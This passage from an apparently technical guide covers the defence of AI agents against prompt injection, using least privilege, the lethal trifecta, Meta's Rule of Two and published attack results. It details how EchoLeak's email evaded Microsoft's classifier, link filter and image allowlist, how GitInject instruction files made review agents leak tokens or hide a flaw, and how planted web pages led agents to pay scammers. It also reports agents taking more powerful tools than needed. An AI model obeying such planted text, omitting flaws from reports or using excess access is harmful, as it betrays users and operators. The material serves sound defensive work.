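The serverless applications were granted a mean of 683 permissions and needed a mean of 2.4. Wildcards, which grant a whole family of permissions at once, inflate the first mean, so the median better describes a typical application. The GitHub figure counts a workflow with one unnecessary permission the same as a workflow with fifty. Some unused permissions have a purpose, such as restoring a backup after a failure. The rate for skills is lower, probably because *SkillScope* counted excessive actions, such as collecting more data than the task required, and not permissions that a skill merely held.

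*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests that excess access persists because people rarely use it. Agents may be more likely to use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between a limited tool that was good enough and a more powerful one. Six of the eleven chose the powerful tool in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Many agents switched to more powerful tools after a limited one failed, even if the failure was temporary. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a test of ten models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that also found substantial over-privilege. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent will leave a spare permission unused, even when there is no attacker.

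### Four ways to reduce access

| Measure | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the permission | use another permission with the same effect | staff take over tasks that need it |
| Narrow its arguments | misuse the recipients, files or records still allowed | someone has to maintain the list |
| Cap amounts | take small sums, up to the cap | busy days can reach the limit |
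| Isolate the system in a sandbox | misuse the tools and sites the sandbox allows | setting it up, and fixing tasks it blocks |

Removing a permission is the most reliable way to reduce exposure to attack, and the easiest to check. Permissions the system has not used in a month or two are good candidates to remove first, provided no rare task depends on them.

Instead of removing a tool, developers can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing email only to certain addresses. They can also limit the data it returns. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 218 apps on Google, Trello, Slack and GitHub and found that many needed only certain parts of the data they requested. It proposes filtering, anonymising or aggregating the data before an app receives it. A scheduling app, for instance, may need meeting times but not titles. Fixed limits must allow every task the system performs, so they are looser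 than any one task requires.

Caps are suited to spending and other activity where the damage is proportional to the amount, such as reading records, which can be capped per hour. An action within a cap can still be wrong. In an example from *Beyond OAuth*, an agent with a $500 limit is not entitled to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container, in which code can reach only chosen files and network addresses. It matters most for agents that run commands, because nobody can list in advance everything a command might do. NIST recommends sandboxes for agents on users' own computers. Commercial products are also appearing. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes one example, the OpenShell controls.

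The network settings need as much care as the files. If the list of permitted sites includes one where anyone can upload files, an attacker can use it to get data out. Looking up a site's name can also leak data, because the request may go to a server that the attacker runs. A sandbox doesn't restrict tools that work outside it, so an email tool with permission to write to anyone can still do so.

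### The support assistant's five tools

The support assistant runs under its own account, since customers write to it by email and never log in to delegate anything. Its inventory before any changes looks like this:

| Tool | Data it can read | State it can change | Exit channels | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mailbox | all past and present mail | none | none | password-reset links sent to the support address |
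| Read customer records | every customer's details and orders | none | the access log, which an outside company stores | passwords that staff have pasted into notes |
| Fetch web page | the web and the company's internal pages | anything a site changes when someone opens an address | the address it requests | temporary keys that the cloud provider supplies at an internal address |
| Send email | none | promises the company has made to customers | recipients, text, links and images | none |
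| Refund | whether the refund succeeded | up to $200 per refund | the payment itself | none, because the payment service holds the key |

The reset links are the easiest entry to overlook. If someone registered the company's courier account with the support address, an attacker could request a password reset and try to get the assistant to pass on the link. The company should move such accounts to a different address. It can also limit the assistant's searches to mail exchanged with the customer who is writing, though the assistant will then miss anything that customer sent from another address.

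The record tool can return only the record that matches the sender's address, and only the fields that support staff need. Someone writing on behalf of a relative would have to wait for a member of staff. This limit also protects the email tool. The company can restrict replies to the sender's address, but an attacker who sent the email would still receive the reply. With the record limit in place, that reply would contain at most the attacker's own record. Replies should also be plain text, with links only to the company's own site.

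The company should remove the general web tool. If the assistant mostly uses it to track parcels, a narrower tool can take an order number, find the tracking number in the company's records and query the courier. The model would no longer write any part of the web address, so it could not reach internal pages. Staff would have to look up anything else or add it to the knowledge base.

The refund tool caps each refund at $200 but doesn't limit the daily total. If all 300 emails in a day led to a $200 refund, the company would lose $60,000. Suppose genuine refunds usually total about $600 a day. A daily limit of $1,500 would leave room for days with more refunds than usual and reduce the largest possible daily loss by 97.5%. After a faulty batch of products, genuine refunds might exceed the limit, and some would have to wait for staff. The company should also allow only one refund per order,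 paid to the original payment method, so that an attacker cannot direct the money elsewhere.

None of the five tools runs code, so a sandbox adds little for them. But the third-party skill might contain scripts, which should run in a sandbox with no network access and no credentials. If the skill needs network access, the company can allow only the one address it needs.

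## Tracing paths from untrusted input to harm, and choosing which to cut

A path to harm starts at a source that an outsider can write to, runs through the model, and ends in an action that harms someone. Comparing the list of sources and who can write to them with the list of the model's permissions shows which paths exist. An attacker needs both ends of a path, so removing either one breaks it.

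### The lethal trifecta

The best-known combination leads to stolen data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally, for example by sending a message, loading an image or showing a link.

To steal data by injecting instructions into an AI system, an attacker needs the system to have access to private data, read untrusted content that can carry the instructions, and have a channel for sending the data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft.

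A single tool can give an agent untrusted input, private data and a way to send that data out. GitHub's MCP server let an agent read bug reports that anyone could file, open private projects, and publish proposed code changes. Willison lists similar leaks in more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the way out. Vendors cannot do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers, because one supplier's tool may provide the private data and another's the means to send it out. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination and not to rely on a filter that catches 95% of attacks.

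### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft, but planted text can also make an agent delete files or spend money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these harms as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
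- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session begins with an empty context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Under that guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, programmers should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

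Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an invented assistant that receives a spam email telling it to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. Removing any of the three properties prevents this:

| Property removed | Change to Email-Bot | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | it reads mail only from trusted senders | help with mail from strangers |
| B | it runs in a test environment without real data | help with real mail |
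| C | it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | time, or replies to new contacts |

Reading only trusted senders is weaker than it looks, since a friend may forward a stranger's message.

An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web without access to private data, then permanently gives up external communication before it accesses internal systems. The change has to be permanent because the web text stays in the agent's context.

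Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or false information in an answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

### The dispute over changing state

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without B can write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter to the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

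Ayzenberg's reading covers most of the serious cases. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical government office with three agents. A citizen's scanned attachment contains hidden text asking for a refund. The intake agent faithfully summarises the attachment, the second agent drafts a decision from the summary, and the third can issue payments. No private data leaves the office, so the trifecta doesn't apply, but the payment system is a sensitive system under the Rule of Two. An operator has to apply the rule to the whole chain, because the paying agent reads only another agent's request.

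Willison's objection still holds when the harm falls on someone other than the user. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C), but has no access to private data. It can fill in forms and send requests to any web address, so a malicious page could make it post spam on other people's sites.

Applying the rule to each session separately leaves another gap. A weblog's commentary on Meta's post, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. The term should include memory, because otherwise an agent could read a stranger's page in one session and save an instruction from it, then load that instruction in a later session that has access to private data and email but not the web. Neither session would break the rule, but the attacker would have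 a complete path. An operator can close this gap by treating as untrusted any memory the agent writes after reading untrusted content.

### Three cases in the same columns

| Case | Source an outsider could write to | What the system could reach | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | an email to an employee | the employee's mail, files and chats | an image request carried the data out |
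| GitInject, tests of automated code review (2026) | a proposed code change | access keys on the review machine | the agent published a key, or left out a warning |
| A payment scam aimed at coding agents (2026) | a web page | a cryptocurrency wallet | the agent paid the attacker |

EchoLeak and GitInject come from researchers' tests. Criminals ran the payment scam, but the only documented payments by agents took place in a test.

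### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many common workplace topics. It got past Microsoft's safeguards as follows:

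1. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
3. The instructions made Copilot put an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's address, so nobody had to click.
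4. The browser accepted images only from approved sites. One of these was a Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source.

Each safeguard was meant to block bad text or addresses, but Copilot could still read mail from strangers and trigger outside requests. Microsoft had already fixed a similar leak in July 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, which the user had to click for the data to leak. Amazon dealt with a comparable flaw in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying clickable links. This is less convenient for users, but a filter no longer has to recognise every way of writing a link.

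Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These options remove that source of untrusted input, but Copilot may then miss information an employee needs.

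A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. A planted email could make Deep Research send inbox data to an attacker's web address. The request came from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have seen it. A list of the ways data can leave therefore has to include requests that a vendor's servers make.

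### GitInject

Many software projects use an AI agent to review each pull request, a set of proposed code changes. In September 2026, about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to Anthropic's tool for such jobs, though some of those projects may require a person's approval before it runs. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that start automatically when an outsider submits a pull request, bug report or comment.

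They created temporary projects on GitHub, submitted each attack as an outsider would, let the agent run, and checked the result. They tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, though not every attack applied to every agent. Of the 23 combinations of attack and agent they tested, 15 worked, and each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Each test gave the same result in all five runs, but five runs is a small sample, and an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

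A pull request can add a project instruction file, which the harness loads as trusted before the review begins. Seven of the nine models tested followed instructions in such a file. Excluding an attack that only ran up the owner's bill, just three followed any instructions in the text of a pull request or bug report. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did, so a project cannot assume that a newer model will prevent these attacks. Two of the instruction-file attacks also worked every time against Claude Code on the code-hosting services GitLab and Hugging Face.

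Some attacks stole access tokens. When GitHub's standard setup step copies a project to the review machine, it saves an access token there by default. The planted instruction made the agent find the token and include it in a public review comment. This attack had all three parts of the trifecta, and the private data was a token that the agent didn't need for its review.

Other attacks corrupted the review. One pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, plus an instruction file claiming that another team checked that kind of code. Claude didn't mention the flaw in its review, but did report it when the file was absent. No data leaked and the agent stayed within its permissions, so a list of dangerous tools would not reveal this path.

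Isbarov and colleagues also measured what several defences cost, using five ordinary reviews and the nine attacks that arrived by pull request:

| Change | Ordinary reviews completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the access token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files, including the instruction files, before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
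| Token, tool and Markdown changes together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted contributors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Stop the agent from merging changes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

Not saving the token should come first, since it stopped three attacks and had no downside in these tests. Running the agent only for trusted contributors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, but it also denies honest outsiders an automated review. Preventing the agent from merging changes stopped none of the attacks, but it would keep a bad review from putting code into the project without a person's involvement.

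The tests also showed why a path traced on paper needs to be checked in the real system. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with those of three simulators on 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 succeeded on GitHub. The AgentDojo benchmark predicted only 4 of these 14 and gave 8 false alarms, while the other two simulators predicted that every attack would fail. The simulators did not reproduce details such as the saved token. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggested an attack that would make the agent move a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked from the project owner's account but not from an outsider's, where GitHub's rules prevented the workflow from starting.

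These results apply to particular versions and settings. For Google's agent, the researchers changed the event that starts the review so that the project's secrets were available during outsiders' pull requests. The theft of the Gemini key depended on this option, which Google documents with a security warning. The providers may have changed their products since Isbarov and colleagues reported the flaws.

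### Web pages planted by criminals

Criminals are now planting instructions for AI agents on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers raised their pages' search rankings and hid instructions where people wouldn't see them, such as off-screen or in the page's metadata.

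One page imitated the documentation of a programming library. It told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested an agent with web access and a payment tool on 26 models, and four of them paid. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the real one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model made this mistake when Zscaler supplied the genuine site.

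The payment scam needs no private data, so an operator looking only for the trifecta would miss it. A spending cap may not stop it. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media, a security news site, that the attackers may have chosen small sums to stay within agents' spending limits. The operator would have to restrict who can receive payments, or remove the payment tool from agents that browse the open web.

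The evidence so far shows that criminals are trying this, but not that they are making money from it. The wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the page requested, and the same site was also set up to cheat human developers. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports instructions planted in web pages outside the laboratory. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

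### Counting the support assistant's paths

In its original form, the support assistant has four sources that can carry an outsider's text: emails, web pages, customer records and memory. It has three tools that can do harm directly: fetching a page, sending an email and making a refund. Any of these sources can influence any of these tools, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 paths. Each cell gives an example of what an attacker could do:

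| Text planted in | Fetch a page | Send an email | Make a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | put someone's details in a request to the attacker's site | send someone's details to the attacker | refund an order that arrived intact |
| Web page | open an address that changes something on another site | put a false payment link in a reply | refund everyone whose question leads to the page |
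| Customer record | send other customers' mail to the attacker's site | add other customers' details to a reply | request another refund each time that customer writes |
| Memory | leak the details of every later customer | repeat a false policy in every later reply | loosen the refund rules for every later customer |

Removing the open web tool deletes one row and one column, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6 paths. Removing the refund tool instead would leave 4 × 2 = 8, and removing memory would leave 3 × 3 = 9. Web access is the best to remove first because it is both a source and an exit. The narrower parcel-tracking tool adds no path if it takes only an order number and returns only a fixed status, such as "out for delivery". If it returned free text from the courier, it would be a new source.

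Darapaneni and colleagues claim that an agent's attack surface "grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum". The number of paths grows this way when someone adds both sources and actions. Restoring the web tool adds one of each and doubles the count from 6 to 12. But adding two sources to the original four, with the same three tools, gives 6 × 3 = 18 paths, an increase of three per source.

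The number of paths for theft can grow faster, because each one also needs private data. Suppose each connector added to an agent brings one source, one store of private data and one exit. With k connectors there are k³ possible paths, so three connectors give 27, although there are only nine items to inspect. Three separate agents with one connector each would have three paths in total, as long as they did not exchange text. Splitting tasks among agents can therefore remove many paths without removing any tools, but it doesn't suit a task that needs several connectors at once.

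The paths serve as a checklist, but their number doesn't measure risk because it leaves out how likely each attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. A path to a $200 refund counts the same as one that leaks every customer's address. The table also omits the knowledge base and the third-party skill, because an attacker would first need help from a staff member or the skill's publisher, or access to their accounts. And some harms need no tool call, such as the incomplete review in GitInject or a flood of long emails that runs up the model bill.

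Paths can also have several steps. An email may cause the assistant to save a note that leads to a refund a week later. The table lists the email and the note separately, but limiting what the assistant can save would break the connection between them.

### Replying only to the person who wrote

If the assistant can reply only to a ticket's author, a planted web page or record can't make it email data to an unrelated address. But the author may be the attacker, so email can still leak data unless the assistant can read only that author's own records and correspondence.

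The limits on reading and replying have to use the same address. An email can specify a separate address for replies, so an attacker might forge a customer's address as the sender and put their own in the reply field. If the harness used the sender's address to find the record and the reply field to send the answer, the attacker would receive the customer's data. Replying only to the sender's address prevents this, even if the mail service fails to detect the forgery, because the answer goes to the real customer. Staff would have to handle requests from customers who want replies sent to another address.

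Memory can get around both limits over three sessions:

1. The attacker's email causes the assistant to save an instruction to record customers' details in its notes.
2. A real customer writes. The assistant reads only that customer's record and replies only to that customer, but it also copies the details into memory.
3. The attacker writes again. The harness loads the notes, and the assistant includes the details in its reply.

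The company can prevent this by giving each customer a separate memory file, which the harness loads only when that customer writes. But the assistant would then no longer carry useful lessons from one customer to another.

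## Judging how far the model will ignore planted instructions

All six remaining attack paths in the support assistant run through the model. An email asking for a refund does nothing until the model proposes the refund, so a model that always ignored planted instructions would close every path. No model does this yet, so an operator has to judge how often a given model fails and against what kind of attacker.

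### Training and filters

Developers train models to rank instructions by role. They build example conversations in which text in a low-ranked role, such as a tool result, conflicts with the user's request, and reward the model for following the request. The examples must also include cases where the model should act on what it reads, such as when a user asks it to follow the steps in a manual. Otherwise the model would learn to ignore useful material.

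This training helps only if the harness assigns the right roles. As long as the support assistant's new emails arrive in the user role and its memory notes in the system role, the training makes the model more likely to follow instructions planted in them.

An input filter is a separate classifier that examines text before the model acts on it. If the text looks like a planted instruction, the harness can remove it, warn the model or stop the task. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also stops more genuine messages. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of genuine emails, the support assistant would lose about three a day. If one email in a thousand were an attack, roughly ten of every eleven flagged emails would be genuine.

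Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes filters of this kind, called probes, that inspect tool results in many of the company's products. In "auto mode", a second classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past two checks. The second check adds protection only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses, and an attack that resembles ordinary business could get past both. The EchoLeak email passed Microsoft's filter by addressing its instructions to a human reader. Training and filters also offer little protection against false data that contains no instruction.

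### The case for relying on the model

Attack success rates have fallen quickly. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Filters have also greatly reduced success rates. VentureBeat reports that browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

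Progress continued through the autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 also improved. This matters because a company that answers 300 emails a day may well choose a cheap model.

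A more resistant model also lets the operator keep every feature. The support company could keep its web tool and memory file, and every path would become safer as soon as it changed models. Resistance also protects against harms that need no dangerous tool, such as the incomplete code review in GitInject, which no list of permissions would have prevented. If attack success rates were low enough, most of the restrictions in the earlier sections would be unnecessary, but the lowest rates come from tests whose attacks are easier to resist than a determined attacker's would be.

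### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 injection attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts), including at least once against every model.

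Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a code file or part of a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker's marketing email has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user.

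The participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

However, the concealment rule lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the rules for its reply in only about half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, but took the harmful action in between 1% and 3% of attempts. The higher figures are the relevant ones for the support assistant, because nobody watches it work and a refund costs the company just as much if the assistant mentions it in its reply to the attacker.

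Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. General ability was a poor predictor of resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the model family and its training matter more. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%) than against agents that controlled a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

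Attacks often worked on models other than the one they were written for. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks developed against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one available. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

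The same exercise gives some evidence of progress outside Anthropic. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, and none of the attacks were written to target it.

### What the developers report

Anthropic's September 2026 figures for Claude Fable 5.1 show how much a result depends on the attacker. In the table, Shade is an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. The first percentage in each cell is the share of all attempts that succeeded, unless another measure is given.

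| Test | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Without injection filters | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 fixed attacks from competitions | up to 15 | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 | not reported |
| Coding | Shade | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding | a stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a screen | Shade | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
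| Browsing | attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

(The last row's safeguards include the classifier that checks tool calls.)

Another safeguard affected some of these results. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier can have an older model, Opus 4.8, answer it instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and the totals imply that attacks worked on nearly nine in ten of these. No attack worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

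That doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking to the weaker model. The distinction between the two models hardly matters to a customer, who gets both, because an attacker who can trigger the switch can attack the weaker one.

Anthropic has since released a newer model, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on prompt injection that follows the new system card. Anyone who uses Fable 5.2 should take the figures from that card and not assume the old ones still apply.

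Other developers test against different attackers, which makes their results hard to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links to outside services such as a mailbox. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate when the attack arrives directly in the chat and a higher one when it arrives through tools and outside content, which is the rate that matters for an agent. Both models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current model, so neither result shows how well it resists these attacks.

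The security company PromptArmor states in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon, part of Google's newest generation of models. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to advertise this. If the claim is right, though, an operator who had consulted any other benchmark would have seen a perfect score for a model that attackers can break.

Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 tries 9.2% of the time, and most others failed 24% to 53% of the time. Gray Swan ran these tests. The gap is too large to be an accident of the scoring and is a good reason to compare models before choosing one.

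### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the defence existed. Developers can train a model on similar attacks or tune a filter to recognise them, and the attacks never change in response. A real attacker can study the defence first, which is what the title of *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, refers to. Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against a particular defence, easily bypass defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

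In the first results from Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%. Anthropic later dropped from its report some older models that participants had targeted in recent competitions, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The rate for Opus 5 then rose to 4.8%. The test conditions also changed slightly, but the newer attacks are the likelier explanation for the increase.

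Anthropic leaves the targeted models out because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This is fair to the models, but each one then faces only attacks developed against other models. The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 therefore measures how well those attacks transfer to it.

The two versions of Shade give a clearer comparison, because they attacked the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the shares of tries that succeeded, with the models' step-by-step reasoning ("thinking") switched on and no injection filters:

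| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Tests with the older attacker underestimated the danger for Opus 5 by a factor of 34. Opus 5 ranked second best in those tests but worst against the better attacker. A company choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on the older results would have picked Opus 5, which did worse than Fable 5.1 against the better attacker. This is also true with the filters on.

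Even these tests may be too easy. Gray Swan trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself, with the filters running, might do better.

Anthropic objects that the coding and screen-control tests are deliberately generous to the attacker, who trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts can expose them. The objection is fair for a private system such as the support assistant, whose prompt and tools an outsider has to guess. It is weaker for a product that anyone can install, because an attacker can run a copy of a coding agent at home, fail thousands of times unnoticed, and then use only the attack that worked.

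### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the competition's average success rate of 3.2%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.968⁵⁰). Even at a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 63% after 1,000 attempts.

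Measured results don't follow this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one, ten and a hundred attempts, and VentureBeat gives similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a test of screen control. The last row uses Anthropic's coding test with the older version of Shade and the filters on.

| Model | Success on one try | Tries | At least one success, by the formula | At least one success, measured |
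|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |

The formula overestimates the risk here mainly because p is an average over scenarios with different success rates. Suppose an attack works 32% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is 3.2%, and for 50 tries the formula gives an 80% chance of success. But 50 tries in each scenario would almost certainly break the weak one and none of the others, so the chance of success in a scenario picked at random is about 10%. When p varies, the true chance is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than the formula gives for the average p.

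This should not reassure operators much, because each has one system and doesn't know whether it is the weak one. If it is, 50 attempts are more than enough for an attack to succeed. Resending the same text adds less than the formula assumes, since a model that ignored it once will often ignore it again.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees what happened can improve the next attempt, which raises p. In the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, but for several models they began to grow faster at some point, possibly when participants found a method they could reuse. If p comes from the early attempts, the formula then underestimates the risk. The two versions of Shade suggest how large this error can be.

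Some attackers don't care which system they break. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the inboxes use the same model and harness, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together, so most such emails would fail everywhere and an occasional one would work on many people at once.

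### A sound test

Tests should use the same system that customers will use, with the same prompt, tools, filters and fallback models, because even small settings can change the results. Attacks by the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Sonnet 5 19.5% of the time with thinking on and 40.3% with it off, while for Opus 5 the rate was slightly higher with thinking on. Gray Swan also found that some of its earlier runs "without thinking" had used it, because a default in Anthropic's interface had changed. Tests in a simulator can miss even more, as the GitInject tests showed.

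The defenders then finalize their design before the attackers start, and the attackers are told how it works. The attackers need enough time to adapt and many tries at each scenario. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive test method that isolates one variable. This lets a company tell whether the model, the filter or the prompt made the difference. Companies without their own scenarios can use the competition's test environment, which Dziemian and colleagues have published along with 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models.

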